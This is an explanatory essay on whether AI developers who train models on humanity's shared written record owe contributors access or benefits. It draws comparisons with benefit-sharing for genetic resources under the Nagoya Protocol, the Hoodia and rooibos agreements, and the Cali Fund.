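# Does training AI on the shared record of human knowledge create duties to share access or benefits?

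## What is taken from the shared record, and what could be owed for it?

Companies build artificial intelligence (AI) models by training them on material that other people made, such as web pages, books, encyclopedias, scientific papers, computer code, pictures and recorded speech. The *shared record* is everything people have written, recorded or published that can be used for training, and a *contributor* is anyone, living or dead, whose work or words are in it. Developers got most of their training material without asking or paying. Many people conclude that developers owe something in return, to the contributors or to the public at large. The dispute draws on moral philosophy, copyright law, and treaties that already require users of plants, microbes and traditional knowledge to share what they gain.

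The argument reached the US Congress in June 2026. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote that AI "is built on our collective intelligence", quoted OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, to the same effect, and concluded that the wealth AI generates must benefit humanity. His bill would take half the stock of the largest American AI companies in a one-time tax and place it in a public fund. His office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimated that the first yearly dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. Although Sanders appeals to the benefit of humanity, the dividend would go to people in America, and if the debt comes from using the world's writing, most of the people owed live elsewhere.

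### How training uses text

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and gives the probability of each possible next piece. The US Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3: Generative AI Training* (May 2025) describes the procedure. Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each with a number. What the function does with these numbers depends on billions of other numbers, the *weights*, just as the result of 2x + 5 for a given x depends on the 2 and the 5. Developers start with random weights, so the first predictions are worthless.

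Suppose a model is being trained on a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". Given "There are few", the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. Austen's next word was "people", so the training software adjusts each weight slightly to make "people" likelier after those three words, then does the same for "in", "England" and every later token. Training lowers −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. This "loss" is 3.9 (in natural logarithms) if p is 0.02, and 1.6 if p is 0.2. The text supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to label them. Another of the Office's examples, from Lemony Snicket's children's novel *The Wide Window*, begins "There are few sights sadder", and training on it adjusts the same weights to make "sights" likelier instead. Over a great many such corrections,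 the weights come to reflect patterns that run through many texts. The calculation is the same for both books, although anyone may reprint Austen, who died in 1817, and the Snicket novel, published in 2000, is still in copyright.

This stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. Developers then refine the model on smaller, selected datasets and by rewarding good answers. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Since the start of 2025, a growing part of the improvement has come from this later refinement and from extra computing while the model is in use. The shared record is therefore one input among several, though many of a model's abilities come from pre-training on it.

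Much of the training text comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of over 250 billion web pages. The organisation that runs it told the US Copyright Office that it had supplied 82% of the raw tokens for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Developers also download whole copies of Wikipedia, buy licences, reuse their customers' conversations and, in some cases, take books from pirate libraries. Developers often describe their data as "publicly available", but the Office points out that this may mean only that the material is online, whether or not anyone authorised its use.

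All of this involves copying, which doesn't use up the material. Economists call such goods non-rivalrous. The astronomer P. K. G. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, contrasts them with the common pastures of preindustrial England, which landowners fenced off as private property. Grass is gone once a cow has eaten it, but a novel is still on the shelf after a developer copies it. This makes the word "stolen", which the technology news site The Next Web (2026) quotes from the text of Sanders's bill, problematic. Williams still thinks enclosure is the right comparison, but concedes that the AI version works differently from the physical one. Developers fence off the model and leave the record where it was.

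Contributors therefore cannot ask for their work back. They can complain that someone else gained from it without sharing the gain, or that training harmed them in another way. The legal scholar Beatriz Botero Arcila describes two such harms in *Who Owns Generative AI Training Data?*. Chatbots may take readers from the newspapers whose articles trained them, and machine-made errors may spread through the web and make the record itself less reliable. She wrote in 2024 that researchers had yet to measure the actual effect. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *US Copyright Office Releases “Pre-Publication Version” of Report on Copyright Issues*, also summarises the Office's view that a model's weights can contain copies of works it has memorised, so in those cases the product contains part of the record.

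The most valuable products are *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A 2025 California law uses training computation as a proxy, regulating companies whose models took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). Whoever holds a copy of a model's weights can run the model and alter it. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns against calling such models "open source", since developers often keep back the training data and code needed to rebuild them. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

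### Who contributed

Authors who hold copyright have the clearest case, because the law already gives them grounds to sue. One well-known training set, the Pile, included 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source. Some authors have since won money in settlements, and some publishers sell licences. *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), from the European think tank Open Future, observes that these deals are between the largest developers and the largest rightholders, and that no licensing market could cover most of the content in training sets. When a publisher holds the copyright, payment may not reach the person who wrote the book.

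Volunteers gave their work away, but often on conditions. Wikipedia's editors generally publish under a licence that requires credit and requires anyone who adapts the text to share the result on the same terms. The GNU General Public License, common in free software, has a similar rule for derivative works. An editor who never wanted wages has little reason to complain of not being paid, but she can complain that a company used work shared on these terms to build something closed.

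Ordinary internet users wrote reviews, forum answers and captions without thinking of AI training. They usually agreed to a platform's terms of service, which gives the platform more bargaining power than they have. When Reddit changed its terms to require a separate agreement from commercial developers, Botero Arcila expected the fee to go to Reddit. European users also have data protection law. In 2023 Italy's regulator temporarily banned ChatGPT, saying that OpenAI lacked a legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk. *From co-generated data to generative AI* (Massey, Simperl and colleagues, 2024) calls such data "co-generated", meaning that people other than its holder helped make it, and reports growing attention to the idea that everyone who contributed should have rights in its use.

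The dead whose work is in the public domain have no legal claim and cannot be paid. If their contribution supports a claim, someone living must have inherited it. Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* that the public did, arguing that copyrights and patents expire because knowledge ultimately belongs to everyone. But "everyone" includes AI companies. Anyone may use public domain work for any purpose without payment, so the expiry of copyright allows a company to train on Austen's novels.

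*Traditional knowledge*, which an indigenous people or local community has developed and passed on, often enters the record when an outsider writes it down. For example, a botanist might record which bark a village uses against fever. The botanist gets the copyright in the article, but the village gets nothing from copyright because it generally doesn't protect facts. Massey and colleagues found significant gaps in the rights of communities and collectives, yet communities that hold traditional knowledge are the one group whose claim to a share some treaties already recognise.

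A person can belong to several of these groups, and most people who have posted anything belong to at least one. That breadth makes a claim on behalf of "the public" plausible. It also makes it hard to see how everyone could consent, since, as Williams notes, there is no way to poll all the authors.

### Four things a developer might owe

Money is the most flexible form of repayment. It can come from a levy, a tax or a block of shares, and it can reach people who never use a chatbot.

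A second possibility is use of the model, free or at a price everyone can afford. Crowcroft and colleagues want the law to protect this as a civil right, and they compare it to the public library. The company would keep the model on its own computers, so it could still refuse dangerous requests or cut off a user who abuses the service.

Handing over the weights goes further, because the recipient can then run the model without permission, adapt it to a neglected language or strip out its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copy. But a village with no computers to run the weights on gets little from them until someone turns them into a service.

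The last is a say in how a company governs its model. The Sanders bill combines this with money, through voting shares that would let a public commission block decisions. But a claim to money does not imply a claim to a say. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, the philosophers Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, and they expressly separate this from any right to say how companies or states govern it. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026), which is about models trained on recordings of brain activity, gives a different list of possible returns that includes shared infrastructure alongside access and payment.

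"Access" means different things in the AI debate and in treaties on genetic resources (biological material that contains units of heredity). Those treaties rest on *access and benefit-sharing*, the principle that a user may take a resource only on terms that return part of the benefit to its provider. Access there means obtaining the resource, as when a drug company obtains a plant. In the AI debate, it usually means that the public gets to use the finished product. In treaty terms, what Crowcroft and colleagues ask for is a benefit, and the access took place years ago, when software copied the web pages. Contributors to an existing model have therefore lost the chance to withhold their material until the parties agree on terms, as a country that controls a plant can.

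### Duties in law and duties in morals

A developer can obey the law and still owe something. European copyright law lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rightholder has opted out, so a company that respects every opt-out may owe authors nothing under that rule. It could still be treating them unfairly. As Williams puts it, "That which is legal may still be unjust". Conversely, a company that infringed Ian Bogost's copyright would break the law but do him little wrong. Bogost, a writer whom Botero Arcila cites, regards unpredictable reuse as one of the pleasures of authorship.

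Moral duties also differ in whether others may enforce them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that fairness may give someone a responsibility to contribute even where it would be wrong for others to force the payment. A duty of that kind is enough to give a company a reason to contribute voluntarily, but the tax Sanders proposes needs an enforceable duty or some separate justification.

Many arguments about sharing AI's gains do not depend on training data. A *contribution claim* does, because it is a claim to a share of a product based on having helped to make what the product was built from. Suppose a company trained an equally powerful model entirely on text written by its own well-paid staff. Everyone else's contribution claim would disappear, or shrink to whatever the staff had learned from others. But a poor country would need medical advice just as much, a translator would lose just as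 much work, and the company would hold just as much power. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, gives unemployment as his reason for calling for a universal high income, so his proposal would not be affected. In his article, Sanders combines an appeal to the collective knowledge behind the models with a warning about letting a handful of billionaires decide humanity's future. Only the first depends on what went into the training set. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh treat such grounds separately. Of their five arguments for sharing technology, the one from the "global tree of knowledge" rests on contribution, and the others appeal to human rights, the good that sharing would do, the luck of birth and the justice of the world economy.

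### The argument to be tested

Without the neighbouring claims, the argument runs as follows:

1. Frontier models depend on the shared record.
2. The shared record is a collective work.
3. Whoever profits from a collective work owes its makers a share.
4. That share can take the form of access to the models.
5. No stronger reason stands against giving access.

Developers have come close to conceding that their models depend on the shared record. OpenAI stated in a legal filing that training today's leading models without copyrighted material would be impossible. In answer to a lawsuit by the *New York Times*, it maintained that no single source contributes meaningfully. These statements are compatible, because a model can depend on the whole record without depending meaningfully on any single source. This strengthens a claim made on behalf of everyone collectively but weakens one made by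 an individual author.

"Collective work" describes some parts of the record better than others. Wikipedia's editors worked together on one thing. Scientists did too, more loosely, since they build on each other's results and expect others to do the same. A million strangers' restaurant reviews look more like separate pieces than a joint project, and someone who wants the second premise to cover them has to explain what makes them one work.

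The moral case depends mostly on the third premise, and everyday examples count against it. A novelist who learned her trade from Austen pays nobody, and people have long made money from the common culture. Williams replies that AI does this on an industrial scale and without any semblance of consent. That is a real difference, but it takes a further argument to show that a practice that is free on a small scale creates a debt on a large one.

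Because the fourth premise uses the word "can", the argument shows only that giving access is one acceptable way to meet the obligation, even if the other premises hold. A company could meet it by paying money instead. To establish a duty to provide access in particular, one would have to show that money is a poor substitute for access.

The fifth depends heavily on which kind of access is meant, since a danger that rules out releasing the weights may not rule out a supervised service. An *outweighed claim* is a valid claim that gives way to a stronger reason, and it may leave a duty to compensate. For example, a developer that rightly withholds a dangerous model's weights could still owe the contributors money.

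## How do treaties share the benefits of genetic resources?

For most of the twentieth century, a company could collect a plant abroad, turn it into a drug and owe nothing to the country it came from. An agreement called the International Undertaking on Plant Genetic Resources declared such material the common heritage of humankind, which in practice favoured those with the laboratories to exploit it. *Bioprospecting the African Renaissance* recounts that governments abandoned this principle around the time they negotiated the Convention on Biological Diversity in 1992. The Convention and its later protocol are the most developed attempt to make the users of a resource share what they gain from it.

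### From common heritage to national control

The preamble to the *Convention on Biological Diversity* (CBD Secretariat, 2011) calls the conservation of biological diversity a "common concern of humankind" and reaffirms that states have sovereign rights over their own biological resources. A common concern is something everyone should help to protect, but it doesn't give anyone a share in a plant that grows in another country.

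Under Article 15 of the Convention, national governments decide who may take genetic resources. A user needs the providing country's consent in advance, and the two sides must agree on terms. Countries whose companies use the material must adopt measures aimed at sharing research results and commercial gains fairly with the provider. Governments should also try to make access easier for environmentally sound uses, rather than simply block it.

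The Convention on Biological Diversity gives indigenous peoples less than it gives states. Article 8(j) requires each country, subject to its national legislation, to respect and preserve the knowledge of indigenous and local communities, to promote its wider use with the holders' approval, and to "encourage" fair sharing of the benefits. A state could therefore insist on its own consent under Article 15 while doing little for the community that knew how to use the plant.

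Articles 16 and 19 of the Convention on Biological Diversity provide for benefits other than money. They aim to give provider countries, especially developing ones, access to technology that uses their resources, including patented technology, and priority access to the results of biotechnology. Both articles make this access depend on mutually agreed terms, so a patent holder has considerable room to refuse.

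### The Nagoya Protocol, step by step

The Convention left most of its implementation to national law, and a provider had little control over a plant once it had left the country. After six years of negotiation, governments adopted a supplementary treaty in Japan in 2010, and it took effect in 2014. The CBD Secretariat's *Nagoya Protocol on Access to Genetic Resources* contains the full text.

Suppose a cosmetics company in one country wants to study a shrub that grows in another, where a local community uses the leaves on burns. The company first asks the provider country's designated office which rules apply. If that country requires it, the company must obtain *prior informed consent*, which is permission given before the company takes anything, by a provider who knows what the company intends to do. The company then negotiates *mutually agreed terms*, a written contract that may cover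 payments, patents, passing samples to others, and what happens if academic research turns commercial.

The provider's authorities issue a permit and register it with an international online clearing-house. The registered permit serves as a certificate recognised in every member country. It lists the provider, the user, the material and whether the use is commercial.

The company then takes its samples home. Its own government must also take measures to ensure that anyone using genetic resources in its territory obtained them under the provider's rules. It must designate at least one checkpoint, an office that collects information about where material came from and who consented. Checkpoints can operate at any stage from early research to sale. If the company later refuses to pay, the provider must be able to seek a remedy under the legal system of the company's country. These checks in the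 user's country were the Protocol's main innovation.

The duty applies to "utilization", defined as research and development on the genetic or biochemical make-up of the material, so it does not cover a merchant who only ships leaves for tea. The Protocol does not set a percentage of benefits to be shared. An annex lists ten kinds of monetary benefit, such as sample fees, milestone payments and royalties, and seventeen non-monetary ones, including joint research, training, technology transfer and social recognition. The parties negotiate which of these to include and how much to pay. In this *bilateral sharing*, one user and one provider agree on terms for one resource. For resources that cross borders, or where nobody can give consent, Article 10 asks governments only to consider a global mechanism.

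The community in the example knew that the leaves soothe burns, so the company also needs the community's consent, or at least its "approval and involvement", to use that knowledge. The community should then receive a fair share of the benefits. These rules go further than Article 8(j), but they still depend on each country's domestic law.

It is often unclear who can consent on behalf of a people. The legal scholar Dutfield describes a project in 1990s Peru in which Washington University and the drug company Searle sought the plant knowledge of the Aguaruna, a people of more than 45,000. One Aguaruna organisation signed, objected to its share and to its exclusion from the main negotiations, and withdrew in 1995. The organisations that replaced it together represented fewer than half of the Aguaruna, and some of their member communities refused to let the researchers in. The final contract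 sent money to communities as small loans and scholarships, but Searle preferred to screen plants at random, had little use for the knowledge it had licensed, and let the agreement lapse in 2000. Dutfield admits to deliberately choosing hard cases. Even so, everyone involved in this one was trying to obtain consent, and the Aguaruna are far fewer than the people who wrote the web.

### The San and the Hoodia plant

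The best-known case began before the Protocol existed. The San, who live mainly in Botswana, Namibia and South Africa, have long eaten a bitter succulent called *Hoodia gordonii* to suppress hunger on hunting trips. In the 1930s they told a Dutch anthropologist about it, and he put it in a book. *Leveraging Economic Growth through Benefit Sharing*, a case study from the UN's World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), reports that a South African research institute, the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), came across the reference in the 1960s. CSIR eventually isolated the appetite-suppressing component, called it P57, and applied for a patent in 1997, which it then licensed for commercial development. Nobody told the San about the patent or its licensing.

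Campaign groups accused the CSIR of breaching the Convention. The San decided that trying to undo the patents and licences was unrealistic, so they asked for recognition and a share. In March 2003 the CSIR agreed to pay them 8% of the milestone payments it received as the product passed technical targets, and 6% of its royalties once the product was on sale.

The San's 6% was a share of the CSIR's royalties, so they would receive much less than 6% of sales. If a manufacturer sold $100 worth of the product and paid the CSIR a 5% royalty, the CSIR would receive $5 and the San 30 cents. Public Eye, a Swiss campaign group, put the San's share at between 0.03% and 1.2% of net sales. According to the group's summary of the agreement, it also gave the San no claim to co-own the patent and barred them from contesting it.

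Even so, the expected sums were large for a poor community, with the milestone payments alone estimated at $1 million to $1.5 million. The recorded payments are much smaller. The Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, reported a first payment of R260,000 around the time that Pfizer, the first large company to work on the product, pulled out. WIPO describes a first milestone payment of R500,000 to the San's trust fund in 2005. If these were separate payments, they total R760,000, a little over $100,000 at the exchange rates of the time, or less than R8 for each of roughly 100,000 San. Later milestone payments may have raised the total.

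The San received no royalties, because the product never reached the market. Pfizer left in 2003, citing difficulty in synthesising the extract. Unilever took over, aiming to sell a diet food, but withdrew in 2008 because the extract fell short on safety and efficacy, according to the medical review *Obesity Pharmacotherapy*. Meanwhile, other traders were selling hoodia capsules, some advertised with the San's name. The patent covered the molecule and not the plant, so the San and the CSIR could do little to stop them. A case study among the CBD Secretariat's meeting papers attributes that trade partly to publicity from the patent and the licensing deals.

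The CSIR had learned about hoodia from a published book. In Dutfield's view, it still had a duty to ask the San, because everyone could tell whose knowledge it was. He argues that knowledge generally passes beyond anyone's control once it circulates freely, except when it can be attributed to a single group or place, and he gives hoodia as an example.

### Naming the source in a patent application

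The San found out about the patent after the CSIR had obtained it. The Treaty on Intellectual Property, Genetic Resources and Associated Traditional Knowledge, which WIPO's member states adopted in May 2024, is meant to make such late discoveries rarer. According to WIPO's summary, it requires patent applicants to disclose the country of origin of any genetic resources their invention is based on, and the people or community that provided any associated traditional knowledge it is based on. Applicants who don't know the origin or provider must disclose the immediate source, and if they don't know that either, they must declare that they don't.

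The treaty creates no right to payment, and its sanctions are light. Patent offices don't have to check whether a disclosure is true. An applicant who leaves something out normally gets a chance to correct it. Countries may not cancel a patent solely for a failure to disclose unless there was fraud. Applications filed before the treaty takes effect are exempt. If the treaty had been in force in 1997, the CSIR would probably have had to name the San, which would have given them and their allies an earlier opportunity to negotiate. But the treaty would not have required the CSIR to pay the San or give up the patent.

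The treaty on intellectual property and genetic resources is not yet in force. It needs fifteen ratifications or accessions and has four, from Malawi, Uganda, Albania and, since July 2026, Peru, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Intellectual Property, Genetic Resources and Associated Traditional Knowledge*. The law professor Chidi Oguamanam, writing in ABS Canada's *68th WIPO General Assembly* (2026), calls the United States a staunch opponent and sees no strong interest among industrialised countries, though he heard unofficially that several other governments were preparing to join. In late September, Brazil's ambassador to the World Trade Organization was still stressing the need for ratifications, according to the WHO (2026).

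### Four reasons for sharing, and four different duties

Governments have agreed on benefit-sharing more readily than on the reasons for it. In *The need for an international legal concept of fair and equitable benefit-sharing*, the legal scholar Morgera finds the term used with a "remarkable lack of conceptual clarity" in treaties and guidelines on subjects ranging from forests to tourism. She traces the idea to two main sources. In the 1970s, newly independent countries campaigned for a New International Economic Order, which combined control over their own natural resources with cooperation based on need. More recently, environmental economists have argued that people who look after forests and wetlands provide a service to everyone else and should be rewarded. The San's case adds a further reason, which is to provide redress for what others have already taken.

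Sovereignty supports a duty to ask a government for consent and then to keep the agreed terms. The government may charge any price or none, and may waive the consent requirement. Its right to a wild plant comes from control of the territory, whether or not it did anything to make the plant valuable, so its claim is not a contribution claim. The San's claim is closer to one, because they supplied the knowledge from which the research started.

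Equity is concerned with who needs the benefit. Australia has the same sovereign rights over its plants as Madagascar, but a much weaker claim on grounds of poverty. A country with no commercially interesting plants might have a stronger claim than either. Morgera also distinguishes sharing between states from sharing between a state and the communities inside it, so paying a government may still leave a village without the share it is owed. The phrase "common heritage" once left plants open for anyone to take, but it can also support a duty to share. Morgera finds that its use in the law of the sea and the agreement on the Moon is based on equity, and is intended to stop a few technologically advanced states from appropriating what others cannot reach.

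If the aim is conservation, payment is an incentive. *Bioprospecting the African Renaissance* describes the hope that profits from rare species would give resource-rich countries a reason to stop destroying habitats. Payment should then go to whoever can protect the habitat, even if someone else discovered how to use a plant that grows there, and it serves no purpose if the habitat would survive anyway. The Nagoya Protocol partly follows this reasoning, but it only requires governments to encourage users and providers to spend the benefits on conservation.

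The clearest example of redress for past use is rooibos, a South African herbal tea. *The Rooibos Benefit Sharing Agreement* (Schroeder, Chennells and colleagues, 2019) describes how the San, later joined by the Khoi, another indigenous people, approached the tea industry in 2010. The industry answered that San and Khoi ancestors had passed on the knowledge in the eighteenth century, that companies had been selling the tea for about 150 years, and that the Convention dated only from 1992 and was not retroactive. It added that selling tea is trade, not research. The industry eventually accepted that its business rested on knowledge the San and Khoi had originally shared, and that there was no time limit on restitution. South African law helped because, unlike the Protocol, it covers commercial use of unaltered plants. Since the 2019 agreement, processors owe a yearly levy of 1.5% of the price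 they pay for unprocessed rooibos, which the two peoples split equally. The paper, whose authors include the San's lawyer, calls it the biggest agreement between an industry and indigenous peoples up to then. Unlike the Hoodia deal, it applied to a product that people were already buying.

The four reasons often support the same claim, as when a poor country conserves a forest from which outsiders have taken plants without asking. They don't in the case of the rosy periwinkle, which Dutfield also examines. The plant, the source of two profitable cancer drugs, originated in Madagascar but has grown across the tropics for about two centuries, and the manufacturer Eli Lilly gets most of its supply from Texas. Sovereignty gives Madagascar almost nothing, because nobody needs its permission to use the plant. Its poverty and vanishing forests give it some claim to help, but Dutfield considers this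 obligation weak and closer to charity. He sees a stronger obligation to the rural Jamaicans whose plant samples and unpublished knowledge led to one of the drugs. The other drug began with a literature search that found a use in the Philippines, and he thinks the researchers had no comparable duty to ask the people there. Even in the Jamaican case, he declines to condemn scientists of the 1950s by standards that nobody held then.

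### How much money has changed hands

In 2026 governments published reports on how their systems had worked since the Protocol took effect. Van Vooren and Gevrenova, lawyers at Covington & Burling, reviewed all 103 reports. Of the countries that reported, 65 had laws on access and benefit-sharing, and 22 of those 65 reported receiving any money. They received about $54 million in total, of which about $4 million related to traditional knowledge. The average reporting period was eight and a half years, so together the countries received around $6 million a year.

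| Country | Reported receipts | Approximate period |
|---|---|---|
| India | $35.1 million | 8 years |
| Costa Rica | $5.3 million | 7 years |
| South Africa | $4.6 million | 8 years |
| Indonesia | $2.4 million | 7 years |
| Brazil | $2.0 million | 25 years |
| The other 17 countries | about $4.6 million | varies |

The first five countries account for about 92% of the money, and India alone accounts for nearly two thirds. Some governments reported receiving nothing, but others left the space blank, so the true total could be somewhat higher.

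Van Vooren and Gevrenova do not think companies are avoiding payment. In their experience, multinationals commonly spend far more on complying with the rules than on the benefits themselves. A large company may spend several hundred thousand to several million dollars a year tracking samples and following more than a hundred national laws. A few spend over $10 million each, which would be more than all 22 countries together receive in a year.

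Covington advises industry, and Van Vooren represents industry on the steering committee of a UN biodiversity fund. That interest is unlikely to have skewed the figures for receipts much, since they come from governments' own reports. Van Vooren and Gevrenova add that the Convention secretariat found substantially similar figures in its own synthesis of the national reports. The estimates of compliance costs are more open to bias because they come from the firm's work with its clients, who would like simpler rules. The lawyers use these estimates to argue for a shared fund in place of thousands of separate negotiations, though governments had already set up such a fund, the Cali Fund, for the use of genetic data. The estimates are plausible given the number of national laws, but nobody outside the firm can check them.

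How disappointing $54 million is depends on what the money was meant to do. The lawyers compare it with the $200 billion a year that countries say biodiversity protection lacks, and by that measure bilateral sharing has raised almost nothing. Some of the money also goes to administration. Brazil's national fund spent at least $315,000 on its own operations between 2020 and May 2025, equal to about 16% of everything the country reported receiving. Someone who cares about redress would ask whether the people whose knowledge companies used got a fair share. The worldwide total can't show that, and the shortfall in conservation funding is irrelevant to what the CSIR owed the San.

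The total also excludes the non-monetary benefits on the Protocol's list. Van Vooren and Gevrenova concede that the treaty was never only about finance and that it marked a cultural shift towards treating genetic resources as part of a nation's heritage. Non-monetary benefits are hard to add up, so they are easy to overlook or exaggerate. Morgera cites growing, though fragmented, evidence that benefit-sharing rarely achieves its stated aims, and that talk of mutual gain can hide the weaker side's loss of control.

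The San gained more from recognition in the Hoodia case than from royalties. The CSIR acknowledged in writing that the San had discovered the plant's properties, and later began exchanging knowledge with them about other plants. According to WIPO, the campaign also helped bring about a South African law requiring anyone prospecting for useful plants to state whether they will use traditional knowledge and whether the communities concerned have consented. When the San approached the rooibos industry in 2010, they had the support of that law, a council that had already negotiated two agreements, and a lawyer who did most of the work unpaid.

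## What happened when genetic resources became data?

The hoodia and rooibos agreements were possible because everyone could identify the plant and the people who first knew its uses. The Nagoya Protocol also depends on identifying a provider, and it works best when the provider can withhold something the user needs, such as the plant itself. Cheap DNA sequencing has weakened that control, because a company can now often work from genetic sequence data instead of a physical sample.

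A sequencing machine reads the order of the four chemical units in DNA, written as A, C, G and T, and saves it as text. Scientists routinely upload these texts to public databases such as GenBank, run by a US government centre. Anyone can download a sequence for free and have a machine build the molecule. Treaty negotiators call this material *digital sequence information*, meaning genetic data that people can store and use without the physical sample. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Guide to the Cali Fund* (2026), governments have not yet agreed on an official definition.

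### An Ebola drug made from a download

Margo Bagley's *“Just” Sharing* (2022) gives an example from the Ebola outbreak that began in West Africa in 2014 and infected at least 28,000 people. A German research institute obtained the virus from a Guinean survivor and sequenced it. Anyone who wanted a physical sample from the institute had to sign an agreement recognising the need to negotiate benefit-sharing with Guinea for any commercial product. But the institute uploaded the sequence to GenBank without restrictions.

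Regeneron, an American drug company, used the sequence to help develop Inmazeb, the first Ebola treatment that US regulators approved. The US government committed more than $400 million to research and development and contracted to buy all the doses Regeneron could make. Regeneron has no obligation to pay Guinea or sell it the drug at a discount. When Ebola returned to the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the US government agreed to supply the drug free. African patients benefited, but their access depended on American goodwill.

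Guinea's legal position was weak even without the download. As Bagley points out, the United States has not joined the Convention on Biological Diversity or the Nagoya Protocol, and Guinea had no benefit-sharing law of its own for a foreign company to follow. The agreement attached to the physical samples was therefore Guinea's best protection, and Regeneron never had to sign it. Bagley doesn't accuse the company of choosing the sequence to avoid signing. In another case she cites, a Canadian team built the horsepox virus from GenBank data in 2017, apparently to avoid the conditions attached to a physical sample.

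The Ebola case had an identifiable provider. Many products have no single provider, because researchers find useful genes by comparing large numbers of sequences. Even Regeneron needed other sequences in the database to work out which part of the Guinean virus to target. Mongabay's *We are walking a long path* (2024) mentions that companies have also been able to use data from hundreds of respiratory viruses without paying. Databases often don't record where an organism came from, so a company that wanted to pay might not know whom to pay. When Bagley and others surveyed national laws for the Convention in 2020, none of the countries surveyed had reported receiving money from the use of sequence data.

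Governments disagreed about whether the existing treaties covered sequences. Some began restricting access to data or claiming a share of the products, and Bagley found at least five national approaches in a survey. Suppose a laboratory compares 3,000 sequences from 80 countries. Under bilateral sharing, it might have to follow 80 sets of rules and negotiate over sequences that turn out to be useless. Bagley proposed a single global mechanism that would leave the databases open and collect money from users. This is *pooled sharing*, in which many users pay into one fund and a formula divides the money without tracing it to particular providers.

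### What decision 16/2 asks of companies

The Convention's members agreed to create such a mechanism in 2022. They adopted its rules at a conference in Cali, Colombia, in November 2024 as decision 16/2, *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2024).

The first clause limits the mechanism to publicly available sequences. It excludes sequences already covered by another benefit-sharing treaty, unless that treaty's members choose to use the mechanism. It also excludes sequences from samples released under a contract, unless the contract allows free publication. So if a community agrees to give a sample only if the sequence stays private, its contract still applies.

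All users of the data should share benefits, but the decision sets rates only for larger companies in sectors that gain from it. A company counts as large if its average over three years exceeds at least two of three thresholds:

- $20 million in total assets
- $50 million in sales
- $5 million in profit

Such a company should pay 1% of its profit or 0.1% of its revenue each year, rates described in the decision as "indicative". For a cosmetics company with sales of $200 million and a profit of $30 million, 1% of profit is $300,000 and 0.1% of revenue is $200,000. A company pays less by using revenue whenever its profit is more than a tenth of its revenue. The clause doesn't specify who chooses between the two, so a large company that made a loss could presumably choose profit and pay nothing.

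The payment is based on the whole company, however little of its income comes from genetic data. This avoids the problem that made bilateral sharing fail, which was working out what a particular sequence was worth. It is somewhat unfair between companies, since one with a small genetics laboratory and a large business in something else would pay on both. Governments left open the option of adding a method based on particular products and services. As an example of the scale, Mongabay's *New Cali Fund plans to make companies pay for benefiting from nature* puts Moderna's contribution at $30 million on $30 billion of COVID-19 vaccine sales.

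A list of sectors that may benefit includes pharmaceuticals, food supplements, cosmetics, plant and animal breeding, biotechnology and laboratory equipment. It ends with information, scientific and technical services related to digital sequence information, "including artificial intelligence". That covers a company that trains a model on genomes, but making a chatbot does not by itself bring a company into the sector. A company in a listed sector is exempt if it doesn't use sequence data, directly or indirectly.

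Public databases aren't expected to pay either, nor are public research and academic institutions. The databases should stay open, but their operators should tell visitors that they may be expected to share money they make from the data. Operators should also require people who upload sequences to give the country of origin if they know it. These rules separate access from payment, so a scientist can download a sequence without asking anyone, and a contribution is due only if a sufficiently large company profits.

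A company that contributes for a year receives a certificate stating that it has shared its monetary benefits fairly for that year and should not be expected to pay more for sequences that the mechanism covers. But the decision leaves national laws on benefit-sharing intact and only invites governments to avoid charging twice for the same use. The certificate may therefore not protect a company from being charged again by a country that has its own rules for sequence data.

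The money goes into the Cali Fund, which the UN administers. At least half should support needs that indigenous peoples and local communities identify. This share can be paid through governments or directly to institutions the communities choose. The target applies "where appropriate" and subject to national law, so a government hostile to its indigenous population has some room to resist it. The rest should support conservation, research and scientific capacity, mainly in developing countries.

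Nearly all these clauses use the word "should", so a company that ignores them breaks no international rule and faces no penalty. The decision invites governments, including those outside the Convention, to encourage payment through policy or legislation. A country could make the contribution compulsory for its own companies, but none has. Georgina Chandler of the Zoological Society of London told Mongabay that "voluntary contributions simply won't add up."

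### How much the Cali Fund has received

The Cali Fund opened on 25 February 2025 at a ceremony in Rome, where a senior UN official said that those who paid in would "go down in history as pioneers" (IISD, 2025). According to Eco-Business' *‘Cali Fund’ aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation*, the first contribution came nine months later, when TierraViva AI, a British start-up, gave $1,000.

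By 20 October 2026 the total had reached $7,085, according to *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report in The Straits Times. The British company Prozomix had paid $5,000 and the Belgian company E-BIOM $1,085. Two other companies had pledged $3,571 between them. If Prozomix paid the indicative 0.1% of sales, its sales were $5 million, a tenth of the sales threshold. If all three companies that had paid used the indicative rates, they were probably too small to be expected to pay under the decision, and no large company had paid.

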